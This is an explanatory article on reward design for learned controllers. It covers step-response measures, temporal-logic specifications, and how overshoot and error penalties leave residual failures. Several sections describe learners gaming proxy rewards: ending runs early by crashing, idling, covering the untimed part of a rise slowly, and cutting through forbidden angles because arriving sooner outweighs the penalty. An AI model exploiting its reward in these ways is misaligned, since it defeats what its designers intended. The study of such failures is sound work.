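# Reward design for learned controllers and the failures that overshoot and error penalties leave

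## Controllers, rewards and correctness

In reinforcement learning, reward design means that an engineer chooses the number a learning algorithm will maximise. In control engineering, the algorithm produces a controller, a rule that turns measurements of a physical system into commands to that system. The reward is usually based on something easy to compute, such as how close the measured value is to the wanted one or how little it overshoots. A controller can earn a high reward and still behave in a way its designer would reject. Alternatively, the designer can use a formal language such as signal temporal logic to specify exactly which behaviours are correct, and derive the reward from that specification. Both approaches draw on control theory and reinforcement learning, while the notion of correctness comes from the formal study of computer programs.

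### The feedback loop and the step response

The plant is the physical system being controlled, such as an oven or a car. The reference is the value that the controlled quantity should reach or follow. A sensor measures the plant's output, the controller compares the measurement with the reference and sends a command, the plant responds, and the sensor measures again. This cycle is the feedback loop. The error at any moment is the reference minus the output, $e = r - y$, and a trace is the record of all the signals over one run.

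A steam condenser in a power plant illustrates the parts of a control system. The output is the pressure inside the vessel, and the command sets the flow of cooling water. The controller must also cope with steam flowing in from outside, which it cannot set. *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (Song, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) includes the condenser in a public benchmark of nine industrial systems.

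A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller computes its command as a weighted sum of the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change, which indicates where the error is heading. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020) cites a survey of over eleven thousand controllers in the refining, chemical, and pulp and paper industries, in which 97% of the regulatory controllers used this algorithm.

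Engineers often judge a controller by its step response. They switch the reference suddenly from one constant value to another and watch what the output does. The part of the response that dies away is the transient, and what remains is the steady state. Four measures describe the result:

- Rise time is the time the output takes to go from 10% to 90% of its final value.
- Overshoot is how far the output passes beyond the reference.
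- Settling time is the time after which the output stays within a narrow band around its final value for good. A band of 2% is common.
- Steady-state error is the offset from the reference that remains after the transient has died out.

Textbooks differ on whether to measure overshoot from the reference or from the final value of the output. Lanari, in *Response characteristics*, uses the final value. The two conventions agree only if the output ends up at the reference. If the reference is 1.0 and the output peaks at 1.2 before coming to rest at 0.9, the overshoot is 0.2 measured from the reference but 0.3 measured from the final value. The settling band in this example runs from 0.882 to 0.918, so the output can settle quickly while remaining below the reference. A short settling time is therefore not evidence of a small steady-state error. An output that oscillates forever has no final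 value, so its settling time and steady-state error are undefined.

Improving one measure can also worsen another. Åström and Murray simulate a plant under the proportional term alone, with a step of size 1 in the reference. With a gain of 1, the output settles 0.5 below the reference. Doubling the gain cuts that offset to 0.33, and a gain of 5 cuts it to 0.17. But a higher gain also makes the output oscillate more, and at a gain of 8 the loop becomes unstable. Adding the integral term removes the steady-state error if the loop reaches a steady state, because a constant nonzero error would make the accumulated sum grow without limit and the command could not stay constant. However, too much integral gain brings the oscillation back.

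### Reinforcement learning for control

Many classical design methods start from equations that describe the plant, but reinforcement learning can do without them. *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (El Mabsout, 2022) describes the algorithm as improving the controller from experience alone, gathered on the real system or in simulation.

Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes the same loop that engineers do, but calls the controller the "agent", the plant the "environment" and the control signal the "action". At each time step the agent receives the state, a description of the present situation, and selects an action. One step later it receives a reward, a single number, and the next state. The agent selects actions using a policy, which maps each state to the probabilities of the possible actions. "Policy" and "controller" therefore name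 the same object. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network stores the policy's mapping.

Adaptive cruise control, another system in the benchmark, is an example. A car should drive at the speed its driver has set unless that would bring it too close to the car in front. The state might hold both cars' speeds and the gap between them, and the action is an acceleration command. Song and colleagues used a reward that rises as the car's speed approaches the target speed and penalises any gap smaller than the safe distance.

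Learning aims at the total reward over a run and not at the next reward alone. This total is the return. For runs with a natural end it can be a plain sum. For runs that go on indefinitely a plain sum may be infinite, so the usual definition shrinks later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ determines how much late failures matter. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$. If the controller acts a hundred times a second, a penalty that arrives one second later counts for about 37% as much, because $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$, and one that arrives ten seconds later counts for about 0.004% as much. An output that drifts off its reference half a minute into the run therefore has almost no effect on the return computed from the start.

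The framework's one condition is that, given the current state and action, the probabilities of the next reward and next state do not depend on anything earlier. This is the Markov condition, and a decision problem that meets it is a Markov decision process. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats the condition as a restriction on the state, which must contain everything about the past that affects the future. For a controller, a penalty on the present error requires only the present output and reference, but a penalty for staying outside a band longer than one second requires a timer, and a penalty for each new highest peak requires a record of the highest peak so far. Unless the designer adds the timer or the record to the state, the same state and action can earn different rewards on different occasions, for reasons the learner cannot observe.

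### Ranking policies and judging traces

The learner seeks the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average over the randomness in the plant and the policy. Rewards thus rank policies from worse to better. A specification states precisely which traces are correct, so each trace either meets it or does not. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines a property as a set of executions, and a program has the property if every execution it can produce is in the set. The same definition applies to a controller and its plant, with traces as the executions. If chance disturbances make a guarantee impossible, the natural measure is the satisfaction probability, the chance that a run under a given policy meets the specification.

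Rewards rank policies, but even the highest-ranked policy may be incorrect. In a task without a fixed end, adding the same constant to every reward shifts the value of every policy equally and preserves their order. An engineer therefore cannot judge from a return of −12 whether a controller behaved correctly without working out what returns the correct traces would have earned.

Averaging over runs adds a further gap. Suppose policy A earns −10 on every run and never violates the specification. Policy B earns −8 on 99 runs out of 100, but violates the specification on the other and earns −100. B's average is −8.92, so B ranks above A. That order may be right if the violation is a slightly cold oven, but it is wrong if the violation is a collision, unless the designer meant a collision to lower a run's reward by exactly 92 points.

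A verdict of correct or incorrect is a weak training signal. It treats a trace that narrowly misses its target the same as one that misses by a wide margin, so the learner cannot tell which way to move. Signal temporal logic can address this by giving each trace a number for how far it is from violating the formula.

### Safety, liveness and five patterns of requirement

Computer scientists distinguish safety properties, which rule out some bad event, from liveness properties, which require some good event. In Alpern and Schneider's definition, an execution that breaks a safety property does so at an identifiable point, and nothing afterwards can repair it. No finite stretch of an execution can break a liveness property, because the good event may still come. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, a requirement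 might be that the output stays below 1.2 until it comes within 2% of the reference, which is a safety property, and that it eventually comes within 2%, which is a liveness property.

El Mabsout's survey uses an oven to show why a designer needs both kinds of requirement. The oven's temperature must never reach 400°F, and it must converge to 200°F. An oven that never heats up meets only the first requirement, while one that overshoots to 450°F and then cools to 200°F meets only the second and may damage its components.

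"The oven reaches 200°F within ten minutes" is a safety property by Alpern and Schneider's definition, although the deadline makes it easy to mistake for liveness. If the oven has not reached 200°F within ten minutes, nothing that happens later can satisfy the requirement. Most practical requirements have a deadline, even if it is unwritten. Wayne, in *safety and liveness*, gives the example of a message inviting a friend to brunch, which is useless if it arrives ten days later. Testing also needs deadlines, because recorded traces are finite and no finite trace can refute a requirement that something eventually happen. Song and colleagues nevertheless use "liveness" for requirements that something good happen within a stated window, and this looser usage is convenient for controllers.

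They built their benchmark to compare learned controllers with traditional ones. It contains five patterns of requirement. They took the requirements from the documentation of the nine systems and wrote them in signal temporal logic. In words, the five patterns are as follows.

| Pattern | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hard safety | A condition holds at every moment, without exception | The gap to the car in front never falls below the safe distance during a 50-second drive |
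| Soft safety | A condition should hold at every moment, but engineers tolerate departures and measure their size | The level in a water tank equals the reference level |
| Steady state | At some point in a time window the system enters a band and stays there for a stated time | Starting at some moment between seconds 30 and 35, the condenser pressure stays within 0.4 units of its reference for 4 seconds |
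| Recovery after a disturbance | Whenever the system leaves an acceptable range, it returns within a stated time | An engine's air-to-fuel ratio that strays more than 10% from its reference comes back within 1 second |
| Liveness | Something good happens at least once in a time window | The car reaches a small minimum speed at some moment in the 50-second drive |

For soft safety, Song and colleagues record the average and largest deviation, which is close to what an error penalty adds up during training. The liveness pattern is meant to catch controllers that are safe only because they do nothing. For example, a car that stood still behind a moving one would satisfy the hard safety requirement in the table.

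The patterns are weaker than they may look. The steady-state pattern is satisfied once the pressure has stayed in its band for four seconds, even if it later leaves the band, whereas settling time requires the output to stay there for good. The recovery pattern allows endless oscillation. An air-to-fuel ratio that crosses the 10% line twice a second, out and back, never violates the recovery requirement because it always returns within a second, but it would violate a steady-state requirement with the same band. A designer who wants a steady output therefore has to specify more than one of these patterns.

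### Residual failure

A proxy reward is one that stands in for the property the designer intends. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* warns that a chess program rewarded for taking the opponent's pieces might find a way to take them even when doing so loses the game, and so recommends rewarding only the win.

A residual failure is a violation of the intended property that the proxy reward does not penalise, or penalises too little to prevent. Pole balancing, a standard exercise from the same chapter, can illustrate the unpenalised case. A cart moves along a track with a pole hinged to it, and the learner receives +1 for every time step before the pole falls past a given angle or the cart runs off the track. Suppose the designer also wants the pole to stand still. A policy that rocks the pole from one edge of the permitted range to the other for the whole run receives the same total reward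 as one that holds it upright.

Cruise control can illustrate the other case, in which a penalty exists but is too small. Suppose that driving too close to the car in front lets the controller hold its target speed, which earns it 10 extra points over a stretch of road, and that the penalty for the short gap is 5 points. The violation still gains 5 points overall, so the policy with the highest return drives too close.

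A controller that has learned badly may violate a requirement even if its reward penalises the violation heavily. El Mabsout notes that agents trained on the same reward can differ widely in what they learn, and that the outcome may even depend on the random seeds that initialise the environment. Longer training or another seed may fix such a violation. A violation is a residual failure only if a policy with the highest attainable return could still commit it. Better training on the same reward does not protect against a residual failure, so the designer has to change the reward or constrain the controller by some other means.

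## What a reward for overshoot or error alone fails to penalise

Suppose a controller must bring a plant's output $y$ from 0 to a reference of 1. A sensor records $y$ once a second from $t = 0$ to $t = 10$, giving a trace of eleven samples. The designer counts a trace as correct if $y$ never rises above 1.1 and stays within 0.05 of the reference from $t = 4$ to the end. Suppose the plant allows only the six traces below, so training amounts to picking one of them.

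| Trace | $t=0$ | $t=1$ | $t=2$ | $t=3$ | $t=4$ to $10$ | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No, it never approaches 1 |
| B | 0 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | No, it stays 0.07 too low |
| C | 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No, it peaks above 1.1 |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 1 | Yes |
| E | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 1.04 and 0.96 in turn | Yes |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |

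A is the response when the controller does nothing. D climbs gradually and settles, E climbs the same way but keeps oscillating inside the permitted band, and F stays flat for three seconds before it jumps.

The designer might try three simple rewards. Each adds up a penalty over the eleven samples, without discounting:

$$R_{\text{over}} = -\sum_{t=0}^{10} \max(0,\, y_t - 1), \qquad R_{\text{sq}} = -\sum_{t=0}^{10} (1-y_t)^2, \qquad R_{\text{abs}} = -\sum_{t=0}^{10} |1-y_t|$$

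The six traces then earn the following returns.

| Trace | Correct? | Overshoot only | Squared error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 0 | −11 | −11 |
| B | No | 0 | −1.049 | −1.7 |
| C | No | −0.2 | −1.040 | −1.2 |
| D | Yes | 0 | −1.2925 | −1.75 |
| E | Yes | −0.16 | −1.3037 | −2.03 |
| F | Yes | 0 | −4 | −4 |

Both error rewards rank C first and B second, ahead of all three correct traces, so a learner that maximised either return perfectly would produce C. The overshoot reward is no better, because it ranks A and B joint first with D and F and penalises the correct trace E almost as much as it penalises C.

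### Indifference

Four traces receive the maximum return under the overshoot reward, and two of them, A and B, are wrong. Both are residual failures because a perfect learner could end up with either.

Other ways of measuring overshoot do not break the tie. If the penalty counts only the highest peak, C still loses 0.2 and E loses 0.04. If it counts only the part above the permitted 1.1, C loses 0.1 and E loses nothing. This last version separates C from the rest, as the specification does, but five traces now tie at 0, still including A and B.

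Suppose the output stays at 0 without any command, while every other trace needs some. If the designer then adds a penalty for control effort, however small its weight, doing nothing (trace A) becomes the single best option under the overshoot reward. The squared-error reward is much less vulnerable to this because A loses a full point at every sample. The effort penalty on D would have to exceed about 9.7 points for A to score higher.

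The Industrial Benchmark, a simulated plant for testing learned controllers, has a standard reward with no error term. The controller has to bring an output from a value such as 50 to a target such as 70, but the reward is minus the sum of an energy penalty and a wear penalty. Gu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) write in *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this reward "simply encourages inaction". They cite earlier work for this claim and did not test it by training a controller on the standard reward. The formula does give a learner no reason to reach 70, but the learner may still act. In their own experiments, the penalties fell when the controller moved two of its three settings to the ends of their ranges. A learner trained only to reduce these penalties could make those two adjustments and leave the output wherever the penalties were lowest.

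### Trade-offs over time

The error rewards rank A last, so they avoid that problem. They fail because they add up errors over time, so a gain at one moment can offset a violation at another.

Under squared error, C loses 0.04 for overshooting at $t = 1$. D is still climbing and loses 0.25 at $t = 1$, 0.04 at $t = 2$ and 0.0025 at $t = 3$. C's faster rise therefore avoids more penalty than its overshoot adds. C would still score better than D with any peak up to 1.54 under squared error, or below 1.75 under absolute error. A longer run would not help D, because neither trace loses anything after $t = 3$.

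Whether such a peak matters depends on the plant. *PICTS* (2025) concerns a learned controller for a scanning probe microscope, which builds an image by moving a probe over a surface. Overshoot adds artificial peaks to the image, and oscillation adds noise. The reward therefore combines a squared-error term with separate penalties for overshoot and oscillation, and a hardware detector monitors the error signal for both during the scan.

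B also profits from a fast rise, but it pays a small amount at every sample for the rest of the run. Its rank therefore depends on how long the run lasts. Under absolute error B loses 0.07 per second, and one more second would be enough to put it behind D. Under squared error it loses only 0.0049 per second, and the run would have to last 60 seconds. A designer who trains on ten-second runs would see B win under both rewards, even if the real system has to hold its reference for hours. (The next section explains why offsets like B's survive training.)

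One remedy is a bonus for small errors. *Predictive reinforcement learning based adaptive PID controller* (2025) supplements its error penalties with a bonus of $0.1/(|e| + 0.05)$ when the error is below 0.05 in size, which comes to 2 points at zero error. Added to the squared-error reward in the example, this bonus would solve the problem with B. It would lift D from −1.2925 to about 12.7 and leave B at −1.049, since B's error of 0.07 is above the threshold. But it would also increase C's lead, because C reaches zero error two seconds before D and would receive the bonus for longer, raising its return to about 17.

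A large penalty on the violation itself can fail for the same reason. In the master's thesis *Reward system design for incorporating control performance* (Delft University of Technology, 2015), Nagaki trained controllers to move a simulated mass with a damper from a random starting position to 0 and keep it there. Nagaki divided each run into modes, each with its own simple reward. In the overshoot task, an idle mode lasts until the mass has covered 95% of the distance, and then an evaluation mode checks for overshoot. If the mass stops without passing the target, the run enters a stabilising mode, where the reward per sample is 3 points minus three times the remaining distance. If the mass passes the target, the run enters a penalising mode, where the reward is −9 points per sample.

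The learned controller avoided overshoot from most starting positions. It had trouble when the mass started within 0.1 of the target, because Nagaki had set the permitted band at a tenth of the starting distance, which was then too narrow for the controller to keep the mass within.

In a second task the mass had to meet a rise time, and Nagaki removed the route from the penalising mode back to the stabilising mode. The concern was that the learner might otherwise accept a penalty on the way to the target and offset it by staying there. With rewards of 3 and −9, three samples at the target offset one penalised sample, and each sample lasted only 0.03 seconds in a 5-second run. Without the return route, a single violation kept the run in the penalising mode until the end, so the reward treated overshoot as a breach of a safety property. This change made learning harder and noisier.

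The same problem appeared in Nagaki's experiments with a pendulum that had to swing upright without passing through a forbidden range of angles. When both requirements had equal weight, some of the trained controllers took the short way through the forbidden range, because arriving sooner made up for the penalty. The learning curve still converged smoothly, so a designer who looked only at the return would have missed the violations. Multiplying the weight on avoidance by ten fixed the problem in that task. But when Nagaki added a speed limit, also with a weight of ten, some controllers still swung straight up and broke both constraints. Nagaki suspected that too high a learning rate was partly to blame. The thesis also notes that the necessary weight depends on the length of the run, since a longer run leaves more time to offset the penalty.

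### Quantities that the reward leaves out

Under squared error, D and E differ by 0.0112, less than 1% of D's total penalty. Yet E's output changes direction every second throughout the run, and the actuator (the valve, motor or heater that carries out the commands) may have to reverse just as often. None of the three rewards contains a term for the command, so none penalises the wear this causes. The specification does not cover wear either, so E counts as correct. If wear matters, the designer has to add it to both the specification and the reward.

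Gu and colleagues make the stronger claim that squared error alone encourages "bang-bang" control, in which the command jumps back and forth between its extremes, because the reward has no penalty for effort. Again they cite earlier work and do not test the claim. The bang-bang controller they show had learned from a reward that included energy and wear, and they attribute its behaviour to the learning algorithm, which can overestimate the value of extreme actions. In the six-trace example, E still ranks below D, but wobbling lowers the return so little that a learner slightly short of the optimum may never get rid of it. Where violent commands also make the output rise faster, they can raise the return, and then even a perfect learner would use them.

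Some recent reward designs also penalise the controller's commands. The reward in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Control for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) combines a term for tracking performance with separate penalties for aggressive actuation and excessive effort. In *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control*, Lagos Suarez, Saradagi and colleagues (2026) penalise changes between consecutive motor commands of a small drone, but warn that a heavy penalty, together with a tight limit on how fast the drone may rotate, leads to large steady-state errors.

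A reward can also fail to measure part of the response. Nagaki's rise-time task required the mass to go from 10% to 90% of the way to its target in 0.6 to 0.8 seconds. The learned controller achieved rise times of about 0.78 and 0.63 seconds from two different starting positions, but it covered the first 10% of the distance very slowly, because timing began only at the 10% mark. Nagaki had foreseen a similar trick, in which the mass would wait just short of the 90% mark until the permitted time, and had blocked it by forbidding backward motion during the timed phase. Similarly, F does nothing for the first three seconds and then goes from 0 to 1 within one second, so a reward for short rise times would rate it as highly as C. The error rewards have the opposite fault, because they penalise F by 4 points for a delay that the specification allows.

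The state must include a clock for a reward to depend on timing, as the Markov condition implies. Nagaki reached the same conclusion using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from examples of behaviour. The mass reached its target in one second in one set of examples and in two seconds in the other. The two inferred rewards were nearly the same, with a peak at the target and almost nothing elsewhere, and both controllers trained on them took about one second to reach the target.

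Nagaki also combined the two tasks by switching between the separately trained policies during a run. The combined controller started with the policy from the overshoot task, which begins with a hard push. From a start at −1, the controller had a rise time of about 0.78 seconds and did not overshoot.

### The incentive to end a run early

Every run so far has lasted ten seconds, but many training set-ups stop a run when something goes wrong, such as a drone hitting the floor. The controller can then influence how many penalties it receives.

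Suppose the test rig also cut the power and ended the run when $y$ exceeded 1.4. Under squared error, a controller that drove the output to 1.5 at $t = 1$ would lose 1 point at $t = 0$, 0.25 points at $t = 1$, and nothing after that. Its return of −1.25 would be higher than that of D, E or F. Ending the run has the same value as earning 0 forever, and a reward that only penalises error is never positive, so continuing can never be worth more than ending the run.

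*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small tests for learning algorithms, isolates the effect in a task with three states. The agent can alternate between two of them until time runs out, or move to the third, which ends the run. The best policy is to end the run at once if every step earns −1, and to keep going for as long as possible if every step earns +1.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) measured the effect in larger tasks, in which an agent had to complete a goal such as reaching a door. The rewards came from an imitation-learning algorithm rather than a tracking error, but their sign had the same consequences. With positive rewards, the agent failed to learn any of the tasks, and every run lasted until the time limit. Negative rewards worked well in tasks where completing the goal was the only way to end a run. In a task with several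 possible endings, the agent trained on negative rewards learned to finish quickly whether or not it had reached the goal, so its runs were shorter but its success rate was lower than with the neutral rewards that the paper proposes.

A penalty for every step is reasonable in a maze, where the run ends at the exit. Nagaki points out that it makes less sense for stabilisation, where the controller must stay at the reference after reaching it. The only way to end the run early may then be to fail.

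One of two common ways to remove the incentive is a single large penalty for ending the run by failure, which has to exceed everything the controller could still lose by continuing. If the reward can fall to −1 at each step and the discount factor is 0.99, that loss can approach 100, so with a penalty of only 10, crashing might still be the better choice in a bad enough state.

The other way is to make the rewards positive, so that a controller loses reward by ending the run early. Adding 1 to the squared-error reward at every sample would give D a return of about 9.7, compared with only 0.75 for the controller that trips the power cut. *DeepMimic* (2018), which trained simulated characters to perform physical skills, relies on positive rewards in this way. When a character falls, the run ends and the character earns zero for the remaining time, which discourages falling only if staying upright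 earns more than zero.

Positive rewards bring back some of the indifference problem. Lagos Suarez and colleagues end a run if the drone comes within 10 cm of the floor or exceeds limits on its tilt and speed, and they give a small survival reward at every step to discourage crashing. Their standard reward is at most 0.80 per step, which the drone receives when it hovers at its target. A drone that hovers level and motionless far from the target still receives about 0.30 by the same formula. That is much better than crashing, so a learner that has found it may be slow to try anything riskier. For a slower controller meant for inspection work, they cut the survival reward from 0.05 to 0.01 to make the policy less likely to get stuck in a local optimum.

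### Distance as the only reward for a quadcopter

Invented traces can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens. Bernini, Bessa and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Formal Performance Metrics for Quadcopter Attitude Control*, provide some measurements. They trained neural networks to control how fast a simulated Crazyflie, a small drone with four rotors, turns about its three axes. The reward at each step depended only on the distance between the actual turning rates $\Omega$ and the target rates $\Omega^*$:

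$$r = -\min\left(1,\ \frac{\lVert \Omega^* - \Omega \rVert}{3\,\Omega_{\max}}\right)$$

Here $\Omega_{\max}$ is the highest rate the drone should reach. The reward has no term for overshoot, rise time or motor commands, and it penalises all errors beyond a certain size equally.

The researchers say they compared more than 16,000 parameter choices. The main experiment covered 240 configurations, combining four learning algorithms, twenty network shapes and three choices of what the network could observe. They saved each network at 30 points during training and tested every saved version on 100 simulated 20-second flights, in which the target rates jumped from one constant level to another.

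They wrote the requirements in a variant of signal temporal logic and generated observers from them, which are programs that check a recorded trace against a formula. They used the observers to judge the flights, but not in training. In the first quarter-second after a jump, the turning rate must not overshoot the new level by more than 10% of the jump. In the next quarter-second, it must differ from the new level by no more than 5% of the jump. A third observer measured how long the rate took to come within 5% of its target.

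The table gives results for two PID controllers and the best network from each learning algorithm. PID1 is the Crazyflie's own controller, and PID2 is a more reactive one the researchers designed for comparison. The first three columns of figures give the percentage of levels at which the controller met each requirement.

| Controller | Overshoot within 10% | Offset within 5% | Target reached within 0.5 s | Average time to reach target |
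|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID1 | 94.9 | 3.4 | 7.7 | 0.33 s |
| PID2 | 100 | 0.5 | 70.5 | 0.41 s |
| SAC network | 96.6 | 99.5 | 97.4 | 0.08 s |
| DDPG network | 98.2 | 98.6 | 99.1 | 0.08 s |
| PPO network | 92.0 | 97.3 | 97.0 | 0.08 s |
| TD3 network | 88.2 | 86.8 | 96.7 | 0.09 s |

PID2 is a real example of the indifference problem. It has a perfect record on overshoot because it is slow. At nearly every level, it is still outside the 5% band when the offset requirement begins to apply. A reward based only on overshoot would rank it above all four networks.

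The networks do much better on offset than we would expect from B. The best SAC network had an average offset of 0.12% of the jump, against 20% for PID2. This is evidence that a reward based on distance can produce accurate controllers, at least when the distance is not squared. However, Bernini and colleagues chose these networks from thousands by filtering for good results on the same measures that the table reports. Of about 5,000 controllers, only 9 met their specifications.

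The good networks' remaining faults were mostly overshoot, in very short spikes after a jump. In the worst moments of a flight, the SAC network overshot by 6% of the jump on average and the TD3 network by 20%. This looks like C's trade-off, since the networks reached their targets about five times as fast as PID2 and a brief spike adds little to the total distance. The researchers expected that training with "correctness objectives" would make the spikes much smaller and confine them to the very beginning of each level.

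Their own diagnosis complicates this explanation because they traced the spikes to spurious correlations inside the networks, where an error about one axis influenced the command for another. In one network they found a connection that helped with some inputs and did harm with others, so training alternately strengthened and weakened it, and its weight never settled. They then trained a network that received only the roll error and controlled only roll, while PID controllers handled the other two axes. The spikes disappeared and roll tracking was almost perfect.

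If a controller can track that closely without spikes, the spikes probably did not increase the other networks' reward. They would then be a fault in learning and not a residual failure in the strict sense, although the reward penalised them too lightly for training to remove them. A different reward might help by penalising each spike more heavily, but the roll experiment suggests that changing what the network observes can also work. Bernini and colleagues planned to try both a new reward and more regularisation, which discourages needlessly complicated networks. They said their immediate next step was to train with rewards derived from signal temporal logic.

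## Why tracking-error rewards leave a steady offset

Trace B in the six-trace example rises quickly and then stays 0.07 below its reference for the rest of the run. Learned controllers often leave a steady offset like this, even when the plant can reach the reference exactly. One cause is that the squared-error penalty hardly changes close to the reference. A penalty on effort, or a controller with no memory of past errors, can also produce an offset but needs a different fix.

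### A flat penalty near the reference

For an error of $e$, the squared penalty is $e^2$ per sample and the absolute penalty is $|e|$. The slope of the squared penalty is $2e$, which shrinks to zero with the error, while the slope of the absolute penalty stays at 1. Halving an error of 1 reduces the squared penalty by 0.75 points per sample, but halving an error of 0.1 reduces it by only 0.0075. Removing the offset from trace B would reduce the total squared penalty by less than 5% (0.049 of 1.049 points), but the total absolute penalty by 41% (0.7 of 1.7 points).

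A perfect optimiser would still collect the last 5% of the reward, but a reinforcement learner has to estimate which commands raise the return. It tries slightly random commands and uses the results to adjust a neural network that can only approximate the best policy. Once the remaining gain is smaller than the error in those estimates, further training no longer reliably moves the output towards the reference.

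In *On-line Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Motion Control* (2014), Engel and Babuška compared penalty shapes on a one-joint robot arm. The arm started pointing down and had to swing to horizontal and stay there. The reward penalised error in the arm's angle and speed, but not the motor voltage. They trained 50 times with each reward and measured the average error over the last 25 of the 100 samples in each run.

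| Penalty | Mean steady-state error |
|---|---|
| Squared | 0.142 rad (about 8°) |
| Absolute | 0.045 rad (about 3°) |
| Square root | 0.249 rad (about 14°) |

In one response, roughly the first ten samples contributed more than 90% of the total squared penalty, but about 60% of the total absolute penalty. The squared penalty therefore left very little for the offset.

Learning became unstable with the square-root penalty, although this penalty gets steeper as the error shrinks and should have removed the offset best if steepness were all that mattered. Some runs ended with almost no offset, while others kept oscillating or settled in the wrong place, and Engel and Babuška could not explain why. The squared penalty also had an advantage, since its learning curve rose three times as fast as that of the absolute penalty.

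Discounting made the problem worse. Engel and Babuška compared a policy that left a large offset with one that left almost none. The policy with the large offset slowed the arm down earlier and so received a smaller speed penalty. In a longer run without discounting, the penalty for its offset would eventually have outweighed this advantage. Discounting made that impossible, because penalties late in a run count for almost nothing. The policy with the large offset therefore scored better on the learner's own criterion. This comparison covers only two policies, so it does not show that the best possible policy would also have an offset.

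### Adaptive cruise control with a known optimum

To tell whether an offset comes from the reward or from the learning, we need to compare the learned controller with the best possible one. Wang, Zheng and Lin (2024), in *Steady-State Error Compensation for Reinforcement Learning with Quadratic Rewards*, made this comparison by running a numerical optimiser and a reinforcement learner (DDPG, one of the algorithms in the quadcopter study) on the same rewards.

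In their first task, a simulated car follows another that drives at constant speed. The error $e$ is the difference between the actual gap and the safe gap. It starts at 5 m, and a run lasts 600 steps of 0.1 seconds. The squared and absolute penalties per step are

$$p_{\text{sq}} = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{e}{15}\right)^2 + \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{u}{2}\right)^2 + \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{j}{12.5}\right)^2, \qquad p_{\text{abs}} = \tfrac{1}{3}\left|\tfrac{e}{15}\right| + \tfrac{1}{3}\left|\tfrac{u}{2}\right| + \tfrac{1}{3}\left|\tfrac{j}{12.5}\right|$$

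where $u$ is the commanded acceleration and $j$ is the jerk, the rate at which the acceleration changes. In the second task, a car travelling at 30 m/s steers into the next lane, 4 m to the side, and the error is its distance from the centre line of that lane. The penalties have the same form, and a run lasts 150 steps.

| Method and reward | Cruise control: offset (m) | Return | Lane change: offset (m) | Return |
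|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser, squared | below 0.00001 | −9.12 | below 0.00001 | −3.80 |
| Learner, squared | 0.27 | −9.24 | 0.023 | −3.81 |
| Learner, squared with integral term 1 | 0.0073 | −9.30 | 0.00018 | −3.86 |
| Learner, squared with integral term 2 | 0.0092 | −9.44 | 0.00049 | −3.92 |
| Optimiser, absolute | below 0.00001 | −19.79 | below 0.00001 | −6.24 |
| Learner, absolute | 0.0029 | −20.30 | 0.000055 | −6.26 |

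The optimiser reached almost no offset on the squared reward, so the best controller for that reward does not have one. By the strict definition, the learner's 0.27 m offset is therefore a fault in learning, not a residual failure. But the reward makes this fault likely because it penalises the offset so lightly.

With a weight of 1/3 and a scale of 15 m, the squared reward penalizes an error of 0.27 m by $\tfrac{1}{3}(0.27/15)^2 \approx 0.0001$ points per step, or about 0.065 points if the error lasts for all 600 steps. That is 0.7% of the learner's total penalty. The absolute reward would penalize the same error by 0.006 points per step, or 3.6 points over the run. The absolute penalty is also 28 times as steep at that error.

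The learner trained on the absolute reward left an offset of 0.0029 m, which loses at most 0.039 points over a run. The two learners' offsets therefore differ by a factor of 93, but the resulting losses in points differ by less than a factor of two. Similarly, the offsets in the lane change differ by a factor of about 420 (Wang and colleagues call it three orders of magnitude), but the losses are about 0.0017 and 0.0007 points. We would expect this if each learner stopped improving once the remaining gain was too small to detect. However, the tables give only one figure per method, without the variation between training runs.

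But the absolute reward produced large peaks in the jerk during cruise control and larger fluctuations in the steering rate during the lane change. The form of the penalty may explain this. Ten small changes in acceleration add up to the same absolute penalty as one change ten times the size, so the penalty does not favor spreading a change out. Under a squared penalty, the single large change is penalized ten times as much as the ten small ones together. Wang and colleagues changed all three terms at once and did not test an absolute penalty on the error with squared penalties on the other two terms. That combination might give a small offset without the peaks.

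### Penalising accumulated error

Wang and colleagues' own remedy borrows the integral term from PID control. They keep the squared penalty and add $w\,(c_t/60)^2$ at each step of the cruise-control task, where $c_t$ is an accumulated error. When they accumulated the error from the start of the run, training became very slow and sometimes failed to converge, so they tried two ways of leaving out the transient:

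$$c^{(1)}_t = \begin{cases} 0 & t < 125 \\ \sum_{k=125}^{t} |e_k| & t \ge 125 \end{cases} \qquad\qquad c^{(2)}_t = \sum_{k=0}^{t} \frac{|e_k|}{1 + a\,e^{T/2-k}}$$

In the denominator of the second formula, $e$ is the base of the natural logarithm, $T$ is the length of the run and $a = 0.1$. The first version has a weight $w$ of 0.1 and starts counting at step 125, so the designer has to know roughly when the car will settle. The second has a weight of 0.05 and doesn't require this knowledge, because it almost ignores errors in the first half of the run and counts those in the second half almost fully.

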